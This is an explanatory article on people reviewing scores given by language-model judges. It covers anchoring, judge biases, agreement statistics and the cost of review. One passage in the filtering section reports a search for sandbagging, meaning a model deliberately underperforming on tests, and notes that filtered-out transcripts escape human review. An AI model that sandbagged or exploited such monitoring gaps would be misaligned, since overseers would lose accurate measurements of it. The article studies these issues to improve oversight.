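# Human review of model-generated evaluations: consistency, cost and systematic error

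## How a model scores first and a person checks

In human review of model-generated evaluations, a language model gives the first score and a person then checks it. The work being graded may be a school essay, a translated sentence, a page of search results or another language model's answer. Organisations use this method mainly because expert graders are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, treats expert human grading as the gold standard and its cost as a main bottleneck in testing language models. It reports that automated graders had an average error of 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale, or roughly one to two and a half points on a ten-point scale. The best of them matched a small group of nonexpert humans at a tiny fraction of the time and money.

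Suppose a chatbot answers the question "Why does the Earth have seasons?" in 400 words. It correctly credits the tilt of the Earth's axis but adds that the Earth is nearest to the Sun in the northern summer, which is false. The rubric (the written list of what earns points) gives up to four points for the right cause, three for factual accuracy and three for clarity. A second model receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and gives 4, 2 and 2. The total, 8 out of 10, is the pre-score, which is the score a model gives before any person has looked. A reviewer then sees the answer with the 8 beside it. If she notices the false sentence, she removes both points for accuracy and the final score is 6. If she skims, it stays at 8. She may also notice the mistake, feel that 8 is about right anyway, and settle on 7. In all three cases the file records a score that a person has approved. The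 main question about this kind of review is whether reviewers catch the errors a model makes regularly or just approve them.

The scoring model here is an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that someone has prompted or trained to score, label or compare outputs. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide the prompt of a scoring judge into a task description, the item, a rubric and, optionally, a reference answer with a known score. Their template asks for written feedback and then a whole number from 1 to 5. Other judges read two answers and name the better one. Small changes in the prompt move the scores. When Li and colleagues shuffled the order in which the rubric listed its five levels, the correlation between human scores and those of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on one benchmark, while that of the smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 0.51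 to 0.49. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated.)

### Five arrangements

A person can enter this process at several points. The arrangements below differ in what the person sees and when.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | When | What it is meant to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind scoring | The item and the rubric, never the pre-score | Before the model scores, or independently of it | Nothing on these items; the scores test or tune a judge that can then score others |
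| Post-editing | The item with its pre-score, which the person may change | After the model, on every item | The time of scoring from scratch |
| Filtering | Only the items the model has not removed | After the model has sorted the pile | The reading of items that look irrelevant or harmless |
| Routing | The items on which the model's confidence is low | After the model has scored | Human effort on easy items |
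| Audit of a sample | A sample, ideally random, of the scored items | After the model has scored everything | Nearly all item-by-item review |

Blind scoring takes the most labour. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues built a test for LLM judges from 2,458 criteria, each paired with an AI-written research report or a log of an AI coding session. Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion as met or not met, and the team then rechecked the disagreements. The labelling took about 500 person-hours, or about twelve minutes per criterion. Blind graders also make mistakes. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay from the University of New Hampshire, points out that people who grade long answers against a complex rubric have no support, overlook things, and revise their criteria as they go.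 The essay is more critical of post-editing because of anchoring, the tendency for a score people have already seen to influence their own judgement.

Filtering is common when problems are rare and there is a lot to review. An online summary of Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4b*, describes a search for sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test. A model reviewed 1,000 transcripts, people manually reviewed 20 of them, and one of those showed possible sandbagging. If any of the other 980 contained sandbagging, this process would not have brought it to a person. Every filter has this weakness, because nobody sees what it wrongly removes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a live version, in which an automated system monitors the model's work inside the company and pages staff who can stop a task.

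Deciding which items to send to a person requires a usable sign of the model's confidence. For a judge that compares two answers, a simple test is to run the comparison twice with the order swapped and send the item to a person if the verdict changes. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of LLM judges, gives an idea of the workload. Averaged over its judges, the two verdicts agreed in 70.3% of comparisons on overall quality and 61.9% on relevance or truthfulness. A reviewer would therefore receive about three to four items in ten, a modest saving. The test also misses errors where the judge prefers the worse answer in both orders, because it treats a consistent verdict as a confident one.

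An audit provides information about the scores without changing them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a user study, had three human raters score a sample of participants' work with the rubrics the judge had used. The judge's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. Checking only the images would have greatly overstated how well the judge agreed with human raters on the other two tasks. An audit provides an independent comparison only if it is blind, meaning that the raters don't see the model's scores before giving their own.

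### Who works this way

Search engines need relevance labels, which rate how well a document serves a query. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's GPT models to assess relevance for Bing. Umbrela, an open-source toolkit with a similar prompt, has supplied labels for a task at TREC, the long-running evaluation campaign for search research. In translation, post-editing first meant that a translator corrected a machine's draft. Some evaluators now post-edit error marks as well. A model marks suspected errors in a translated sentence, and the annotator removes, adds or corrects marks before scoring.

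Human markers also disagree, and schools and examiners have dealt with this problem for longer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studies LLMs that score essays, using methods that educational researchers developed for human markers. Every LLM scored every essay repeatedly, for a total of more than 100,000 scoring events, which is more than any human panel could manage.

AI developers publish checks of their own graders, in varying depth. The study by Peng and colleagues, some of whom work at Tencent's model laboratory Hunyuan, is the most thorough of those mentioned here, with human labels on every item. For HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, OpenAI used agreement between doctors as the standard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company found that its GPT-4.1 grader matched doctors' judgements about as well as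 doctors match one another. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a lighter check, in which the company regraded 250 prompts with GPT-5 and investigated by hand where the two graders disagreed. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of responses even-handed when one of them had merely acknowledged the request. This method, routing by disagreement, misses any mistake the two models share. Such checks can also go out of date. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that its graders change over time, so readers should not compare the new scores directly with most of those in earlier cards.

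### Random and systematic error

Suppose two judges score four long answers, and a careful panel of experts has established the score each answer deserves. The third answer is the one about the seasons.

| Answer | Deserved score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 (seasons) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Judge A is off by one point on every answer, twice too high and twice too low. This is random error, and it cancels out over many items. If the errors are independent, the average over 100 such answers will typically be wrong by about a tenth of a point. Judge B adds two points to every answer. This is systematic error, or bias, which goes in the same direction across a class of items, here long answers. The average is still two points too high whether it covers 100 answers or 100,000. If each score is the deserved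 score plus a constant bias *b* and a random error with standard deviation *σ*, the expected squared error of an average over *n* items is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*, and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows.

The same arithmetic applies when a judge scores a single item repeatedly. When Peng and colleagues took the majority of several votes from one judge, most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Further votes did little, because they cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time. Votes from different models should do better, and some evidence supports this. Among three leading judges, the sets of wrong verdicts overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. However, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) argues that the usual defences (several judge models, agreement statistics, reversed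 order) reduce variation among judges but leave the biases they share. Both findings can hold, because a panel can outvote one model's bias, but detecting a bias that all its models share requires a comparison from outside the panel, such as blind human scores.

Scores are reliable if they agree with each other when repeated, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Judge B could return the same four numbers every day for a year and be perfectly reliable, but a teacher using those scores with a pass mark of 6 would still pass four answers when only two deserved it. The distinction matters when developers offer agreement among automated graders as evidence. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that the card's evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

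### How to express agreement as a number

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance agreement can inflate it. If two raters each pass a random 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% of items on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the two raters just described, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. The two human groups in the study by Peng and colleagues agreed on 90.4% of criteria, but their kappa was 0.808 because they would have agreed on only about half by chance. Essay scoring commonly uses quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement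 by the square of the difference between the scores, so scores of 2 and 5 count nine times as heavily as scores of 4 and 5.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The four answers above form six pairs. Judge A has four in the right order and two reversed, which gives a tau of 0.33. Judge B has all six right, which gives a tau of 1, even though it scores every answer two points too high. Tau is therefore suited to finding which system is best, but it can't detect a judge that scores everything too high or too low by the same amount. When the ranking is of whole systems, tau can also hide disagreement about single items. Dietz and colleagues cite work on dialogue systems by Mehri and Eskenazi in which human and automatic scores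 ranked the systems identically, but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric.

F1 measures how well a judge finds things such as errors. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error, and a judge flags 25 answers, 15 of them correctly. Its precision (the share of flags that are right) is 0.60 and its recall (the share of errors found) is 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. A judge that flagged nothing would reach 80% agreement on these answers but have an F1 of zero.

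### Known biases of LLM judges

Summaries often give a standard size for each bias. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), for instance, lists 5–15% for position bias and 10–25% for self-preference. Measurements of individual judges vary too much for such figures to be much help in choosing a judge.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer on average, for every criterion and language. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite bias on a set of summaries. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave verdicts that depended on the order in 908 comparisons, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and a much weaker bias.

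Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. When human annotators in *PRIMEAPE* called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. One exception is Claude Sonnet 4, the only one of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) that preferred the concise answer. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete, so choosing the longer answer is not always a mistake.

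Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured it on medical questions and reports that Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers by 0.97 rank places when it ranked answers, compared with 0.02 on the measure based on answer scores. How biased a judge appears can therefore depend on what the evaluator asks it to do.

Leniency is a tendency to score too high, and severity is a tendency to score too low. *MedPsy* (2026), which introduces a family of small medical models, used three judges on HealthBench. The judges ranked the finished models in the same order but gave them different scores, with CompassJudger-2-32B scoring highest and GPT-OSS-120B lowest. A judge's leniency can also vary by task. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict about coding sessions, where it treated optional conditions as requirements, and more lenient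 about research reports.

A rater shows central tendency when its scores crowd towards the middle of the scale and it seldom gives the highest or lowest. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on drawings of a clock face, which clinicians score from 0 to 5 to screen for cognitive impairment. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt raised the share of correct 5s from 22% to 52% but did not remove the pattern. Yet without examples, GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, about the same as the best model trained specifically for the task.

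## How seeing the model's score changes the reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who sees the model's score before giving her own usually scores closer to it than she would have without seeing it. This can make her final score better or worse, depending on why she moved toward the model's.

The reviewer may have changed her score because of anchoring, which occurs even when the number seen carries no information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They estimated 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. Researchers have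 since found the effect in courtroom sentencing and property valuation, even among experts and people who knew about it.

A reviewer shows automation bias when she accepts a machine's output with less checking than its accuracy warrants, for instance by skimming an answer because a model has already graded it. She could do this without feeling drawn towards the particular score the model gave.

Reviewers may also defer reasonably, giving the pre-score as much weight as its accuracy deserves. A reviewer who can't decide whether an explanation earns two points for clarity or three, and who knows that the judge has scored clarity accurately in the past, is right to rely on its score.

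The final score doesn't show why a reviewer moved towards the model's score. Suppose a strict reviewer would have given the answer about the seasons a 5, but sees the model's 8 and settles on 6. She may have started from the 8 and adjusted too little, read too little of the answer, or realised that she was being harsh.

### A simple model of the pull

A weighted average describes the reviewed score:

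*R* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wM*

*H* is the score the reviewer would have given on her own, *M* is the model's pre-score and *R* is the score she records. The anchor weight *w* is the weight *M* gets in *R*, from 0 if she ignores the model to 1 if she records its score unchanged. If *H* is 5, *M* is 8 and *w* is 0.4, then *R* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8, or 6.2.

Any bias in the pre-score carries over to the final score, multiplied by *w*, the weight the reviewer gives the pre-score. Judge B in the earlier example added two points to every long answer, so reviewers with a weight of 0.4 would leave 0.8 points of that bias in each final score. The same formula fits the wheel of fortune experiment, where the two numbers on the wheel were 55 apart and the estimates were 20 apart. This implies a weight of about 0.36 for a number that should have had no weight.

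The formula describes an average, and different behaviour can produce the same average. If four reviewers in ten accept the 8 and the other six give a 5, the mean is again 6.2, although nobody gave a score between 5 and 8. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) suggests that real groups behave partly in this way. Across four tasks, participants changed their first answer after advice in roughly a third to a little over half of cases and otherwise kept it.

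### How to measure the weight

Once a reviewer has seen the pre-score, nobody can observe *H*, the score she would have given without it. Researchers can estimate it by choosing at random which reviewers see the pre-score. The two groups are alike on average, so the blind group's average estimates the average *H* for both. Suppose the blind scores average 5.5, the pre-scores 7.5 and the reviewed scores 6.3. The reviewed scores are 0.8 points above the blind scores, out of a 2-point gap between the blind scores and the pre-scores, so *w*, the weight reviewers give the pre-score, is 0.4. This calculation fails if the pre-scores and blind scores have the same average, and researchers must then compare the scores item by item.

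Altering the pre-score avoids that problem. If some reviewers see a 5 and others see an 8 on identical work, *w* is the difference between the two groups' average final scores divided by 3. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They also randomly labelled the score as coming from an AI or a human, which separates trust in machines from the effect of the score itself. According to Silicon Canals, teachers who saw a 5 on an exercise worth 8 gave final marks that were still off by 1.384 points on average, even when the label named a human marker. If those teachers would have averaged 8 on their own, the weight was about 0.46. It would be lower if some of the gap came from their own marking errors.

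Researchers can also ask each person for a first answer (*H*), show the model's advice (*M*) and let the person give a revised answer (*R*). The weight of advice is then (*R* − *H*)/(*M* − *H*), the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person moves. This ratio is undefined when the first answer equals the advice and unstable when the two are close, so researchers have to decide which cases to drop, and their choice of method affects the result. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a fitted weight of 0.55 for a personal AI assistant, but a weight of advice of 0.41 after the researchers dropped small gaps and cut off ratios outside the range from 0 to 1. The fitted weight also has large sampling uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.70.

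When participants in the same experiment saw recommendations from both an enterprise AI and a personal one, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own forecast. If reviewers gave the same weights to the scores of two judges that shared a bias, they would pass on about two-thirds of that bias.

### When leaning on the model is right

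Suppose the reviewer and the model both make random errors, with variances *σ*²ᴴ and *σ*²ᴹ. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much the errors scatter.) Suppose also that neither leans in one direction, and that an error by one tells us nothing about an error by the other. The variance of the reviewed score is then

(1 − *w*)²*σ*²ᴴ + *w*²*σ*²ᴹ

and the weight that makes it smallest is

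*w*\* = *σ*²ᴴ / (*σ*²ᴴ + *σ*²ᴹ)

The less accurate the reviewer is relative to the model, the more weight she should give the model's score. If they are equally accurate, the best weight, *w*\*, is 0.5, and the reviewed score has half the variance of either score alone. Any weight above zero and below twice *w*\* gives a better result than her own score, so when the two are equally accurate, even a reviewer who moves 90% of the way to the model's score improves on her own. A rule that reviewers must never change their scores after seeing the model's would prevent this improvement.

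Reviewers adjust their reliance on advice to its quality, but not enough. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) summarises experiments in which advice shifted numerical estimates by almost 50% when people considered it perfect, about 30% when they considered it average and about 10% when they considered it bad. People who know that advice is bad should not change their estimates at all. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues which found that people relied too heavily on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

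Combining the scores also helps less if the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes, perhaps because both score fluent prose too highly. If their errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, averaging the two scores reduces the error variance by a tenth, compared with a half if the errors were uncorrelated.

### A biased model

The argument for relying on the model assumes that its errors have no consistent direction, which is often false. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared Anthropic's coding agent with human marking of handwritten university exams. Total scores correlated at 0.97, yet the agent's were 0.68 marks higher on average, even though it had three structured rubric files. A bias of this size matters most to students near a grade boundary. *LLM Judges as Raters* found larger differences in severity. Two models whose scores correlated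 equally well with human scores disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A reviewer who trusted both models because of these correlations would have no warning of this. Her experience can also go out of date, since one upgrade within a model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

Let *b* be the model's average bias, and assume that the reviewer has none. The best weight on a single answer falls to *σ*²ᴴ / (*σ*²ᴴ + *σ*²ᴹ + *b*²). If the organisation wants the average over *n* answers, the best weight is

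*σ*²ᴴ / (*σ*²ᴴ + *σ*²ᴹ + *nb*²)

which approaches zero as *n* grows, because averaging cancels the reviewers' random errors but not the bias they have absorbed from the model.

Suppose reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while the model's have a standard deviation of 1 point and a constant upward bias of 1 point. For a single answer, the best weight on the model's score is then 0.53. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures how far scores typically are from the deserved score.

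| | Error on one answer | Error in the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Reviewer alone, blind | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| Reviewer who sees the pre-score, *w* = 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.54 |

When reviewers see the model's score, their individual marks become more accurate, but the error in the average more than triples. A teacher returning essays to individual students could therefore reasonably show reviewers the score, while a laboratory reporting a benchmark result could reasonably withhold it. For the laboratory's average of 100 answers, the best weight for a reviewer to give the model's score is 0.02.

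Reviewed scores are also poor evidence of the model's accuracy, because the model influenced them. Rearranging the formula gives *R* − *M* = (1 − *w*)(*H* − *M*). With a weight of 0.4, a real difference of 3 points between the reviewer and the model appears in the records as 1.8. An evaluator who used these records to test the model would greatly overestimate its accuracy. Differences between two reviewers who see the same pre-score shrink by the same factor, so they can agree more closely even if neither has read more carefully.

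### An experiment with suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect on labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They asked crowdworkers (people paid for short online tasks) to mark which of 20 labels applied to each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 resources and vaccine decisions. The labels included "Employers" as an influence on health decisions and "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A second set of 200 excerpts, with its own labels, came from conversations before Boston's 2021 mayoral election.

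A control group worked unaided, while three other groups saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. The first saw the suggestions as a line of text, the second saw the same line with a note that they came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted in the interface. The researchers repeated the first version with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts. They preregistered their hypotheses. Schroeder and colleagues report 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations in their preprint, but 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations in the abstract listed by the Association for Computational Linguistics.

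The suggestions were expected to save time, but annotators who saw them took longer. On the New York excerpts, unaided annotators took an average of 54.3 seconds per excerpt. Those who saw highlighted suggestions took 66.2 seconds, those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text took 78 to 79, and those who saw Llama's took 91.1. On the Boston excerpts, the average rose from 72.2 seconds without suggestions to 84.4 with them. However, annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for some or all of the difference.

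On the New York excerpts, annotators who were shown suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. The researchers had mixed in test questions on which earlier annotators had almost all agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of these overall, with no significant difference between the groups, so the suggestions raised confidence without measurably changing basic understanding. *Right, No Matter Why* similarly reports that people become more confident in a decision after receiving advice, whether or not they take it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she has checked the model's work.

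The labels changed a great deal. The table shows results for the New York excerpts and GPT-4. The ranges cover all three ways of presenting the suggestions, and the last three rows compare unaided labels with labels from annotators who saw plain text.

| | Unaided annotators | Annotators who saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
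| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Its F1 on "Health Education & Support" | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Excerpts with the label "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its F1 rose by 0.32 on average, and by 0.56 on the health education label, because the human labels had moved towards GPT-4's. Llama's average rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. The change in the human labels also affects what a public health department would learn from the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the three personal motives for vaccination in the unaided labels, but tied for second when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions.

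A rough anchor weight for labels is the share of suggestions people adopt that they would otherwise have rejected. Without seeing GPT-4's labels, majorities disagreed with 60% of them. Assuming that suggestions never put people off a label, majorities that saw them adopted about 70 to 80% of the ones they would otherwise have rejected. The effect on each person was probably smaller, because voting can magnify a shift. If each of five people independently chooses a label with a probability of 40%, a majority chooses it 32% of the time. If the individual probability rises to 65%, a majority chooses it 76% of the time.

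We can't tell from the experiment whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse, because unaided annotators agreed with each other only to a low or moderate degree and the researchers had no set of correct answers. Some people may have overlooked labels in a long list of checkboxes, in which case the suggestions were useful reminders. GPT-4 may also have applied "Health Education & Support" differently from most annotators, who then adopted its usage. Either explanation is consistent with the results in the table, and choosing between them would require items with known answers. Even if every change was an improvement, the F1 was still inflated, because the aided labels were no longer an independent standard for measuring GPT-4.

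Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be harder to sway than crowdworkers. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, a study with a Ghanaian non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. The non-profit's trained evaluators graded application essays from 1 to 5. In one arm of the experiment, they recorded a grade, saw GPT-4's grade, and then made a final decision. They overrode the model in most cases. They were about 25% less likely to follow it when the applicant had used a language model to write the essay, which GPT-4 did not penalise.

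Overriding the model did not lead to better decisions. Applicants graded by GPT-4 alone were 73% more likely to be hired than those graded by people alone, while showing evaluators the model's grade brought no significant improvement. The interviewers did not know how anyone's essay had been graded, so the model had no direct influence on them. However, the hiring rate counts everyone who applied, so some of the gain could have come from GPT-4 passing more applicants to interview. If GPT-4's grades were better, the evaluators showed algorithm aversion, meaning they distrusted an algorithm that deserved more weight. The evaluators differed from the crowdworkers in training and task, and had committed to a grade before seeing the model's, so the two experiments cannot show which difference mattered most.

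### Whether a second model escapes the pull

An organisation might replace the human reviewer with a second language model, which doesn't get tired or hurry. The second model can still be anchored if its prompt contains the first model's score. Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip tested eight LLM judges on 20 fixed texts, using a scale from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Others also labelled the text a revision and included an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew this score at random from below 4, the mark needed for acceptance, so it carried no information about the text.

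Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the prior score. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71, which reduced Claude's acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. The prompts with a prior score also contained an attempt number, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number.

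The weighted average fits some of these results better than others. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, and the size of the overall drop also implies a weight of about a quarter. On a piece of creative writing, its average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the drop was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so it seems to have come from seeing a low earlier score, regardless of how low that score was.

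The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into compliant, drifting from the approved purpose, and prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors (21.62%) when it was not shown the old label and 25 (11.26%) when it was. The paper's statement that prior labels blocked 48% of error corrections describes this relative fall, which is about 10 percentage points in absolute terms. GPT-4.1 was a weak reviewer even without the old label, since it missed nearly four errors in five.

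On the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a random false label instead. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly on its own, and it switched to the false label on 17 of them, or 10.18%. The classifier's real mistakes influenced GPT-4.1 more. Among the mislabelled messages, the share on which it chose the classifier's wrong label rose from 66% without the label to 82% with it. GPT-4.1 therefore switched to the wrong label in nearly half of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen a different one, compared with about 8% for the random false labels. The classifier's own mistakes, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch, probably fell on harder messages and were more plausible.

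A warning to disregard earlier scores removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages with false labels, although GPT-4.1 still switched to the false label on 7 of the 163 messages it had judged correctly. The warning barely changed the drop in the summary's score, and asking the model to reason step by step increased that drop from 0.43 points to 0.63. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is safer than relying on these instructions.

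Showing a model a correct prior score can raise its measured accuracy, as we would expect if the model reasonably defers to that score. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) asked models to review 98 health research papers and rate them from 1 to 4. The papers came from a university's preparations for the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of research. When the prompt included the score that specialist reviewers had given, the share of papers on which Llama 3.1 405B matched that score rose from 64% to 84%. Because accuracy was measured against the same score the model had been shown, the gain shows that the model followed the score, not that it judged the papers better.

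In a separate test, Preiss and Yang supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn. The models' final scores matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. A model that ignored the supplied score would have matched it 25% of the time, so the models were far from copying it.

The supplied score also affected the model's written reviews. They usually gained praise and lost criticism when the score raised a rating that had been too low, and tended to lose claims of novelty when it lowered one that had been too high. The reviews covered more than three-quarters of the strengths that specialists had noted in papers the model had at first rated too low, but less than a quarter of the weaknesses they had noted in papers it had rated too high. Another language model judged this coverage, and no specialist checked its decisions. If the pattern is real, a person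 who reads the model's explanation to decide whether a score is too high will find few of the reasons for lowering it.

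## What review costs and when it saves time

An organisation that says pre-scores save its reviewers time may be measuring any of four things, each of which can improve without the scores getting better.

| Saving | How to measure it | What can improve it without better scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Seconds a person spends on each answer, translation or label | Skimming |
| Time per error found | Total time divided by the number of errors on record | Accepting false errors that the model suggested |
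| Items removed from the queue | Share of items that no person opens | Removing items that contain errors |
| Items needed for the same conclusion | Number of scored items at which, for example, a ranking settles | A bias that all the reviewers share |

Reviewers can take longer on each item but less time per error marked, as happened in a machine translation study that used no model pre-scores. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) gave professional translators clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a more detailed scale for judging translations. The translators' time per segment (a paragraph or so of text) rose from 151 to 167 seconds, but they marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8, so the time per error fell from 54 to 48 seconds.

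### A cost model

Let *h* be the average time a person takes to score an item without help. A reviewer takes *r* to read the item and check the pre-score. If she changes a share *p* of the pre-scores and each change takes *c*, the average review time is

*r* + *pc*

Review saves time when checking a model's score, and correcting it if needed, takes less time on average than scoring from scratch. Suppose scoring from scratch takes 60 seconds per item, reading and checking take 45, and the reviewer corrects 30% of the model's scores at 20 seconds each. Review then takes an average of 45 + 0.3 × 20 = 51 seconds per item, which saves 15%.

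In this example, a model accurate enough to halve the share of corrections would save only 3 seconds per item. Extra reading has a larger effect. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a 60-word explanation of the pre-score takes 15 seconds to read. Review would then take 66 seconds, longer than scoring from scratch. Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, whose annotators took longer when they had suggested labels to read and rate.

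If a filter removes a share *f* of the items, the average time over the whole pile is (1 − *f*)(*r* + *pc*). Removing a quarter of the items lowers the average from 51 seconds to about 38. The actual average would probably be slightly higher, because the items a model marks as clean are also the ones a reviewer would have passed most quickly.

The number of items an organisation needs for a given precision is proportional to *σ*², the variance of the random errors. If review reduces the standard deviation by a tenth, the organisation needs about a fifth fewer items, since 0.9² is 0.81, but any bias remains. The table applies each saving in turn to 1,000 items.

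| Arrangement | Items a person sees | Seconds per item seen | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring from scratch | 1,000 | 60 | 16.7 |
| Review of every item | 1,000 | 51 | 14.2 |
| Review after filtering out a quarter | 750 | 51 | 10.6 |
| The same, with a fifth fewer items | 600 | 51 | 8.5 |

The total falls by 8.2 hours, or nearly half. Looking at fewer items saves 5.7 of those hours, and working faster on each item saves only 2.5. The last row is also optimistic, because a filter tends to remove easy items on which scores hardly vary, so the remaining scores may vary more. Checking the model by blind-scoring a random 5% of the items would add an average of only 3 seconds per item.

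### Reading time as a floor

A reviewer can't properly judge an answer she hasn't read, so reading time limits how much time review can save. The 400-word answer about the seasons takes about 100 seconds to read. If scoring it from scratch takes 150 seconds, a reviewer who reads all of it can save at most 50 seconds, or a third. A reported saving of 70% would mean that reviewers spent 45 seconds on it, less than half the time it takes to read once. A large saving per item is therefore a reason to suspect that reviewers are checking less.

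However, reading may take less time than the rest of the work. An unaided grader also has to search for mistakes, decide how serious each one is and record it. If a model points to the false sentence about the Earth's distance from the Sun, the reviewer may finish much sooner, even though she has read every word.

Evidence from translation gives this objection some support. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) used source segments that averaged 18 words. Reading a segment and its translation once takes roughly 9 seconds, but unaided annotators took 58. The time they spent correlated only weakly with the length of the translation (0.19). For texts this short, a reviewer could save a great deal of time and still read everything.

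But the objection applies only to errors the model has found. To find the ones it missed, the reviewer has to search the rest of the text much as she would have without help. A large time saving is reasonable if the model misses very little, but if it misses a lot, the saving probably means that reviewers have stopped searching.

### Pre-filled errors in translations

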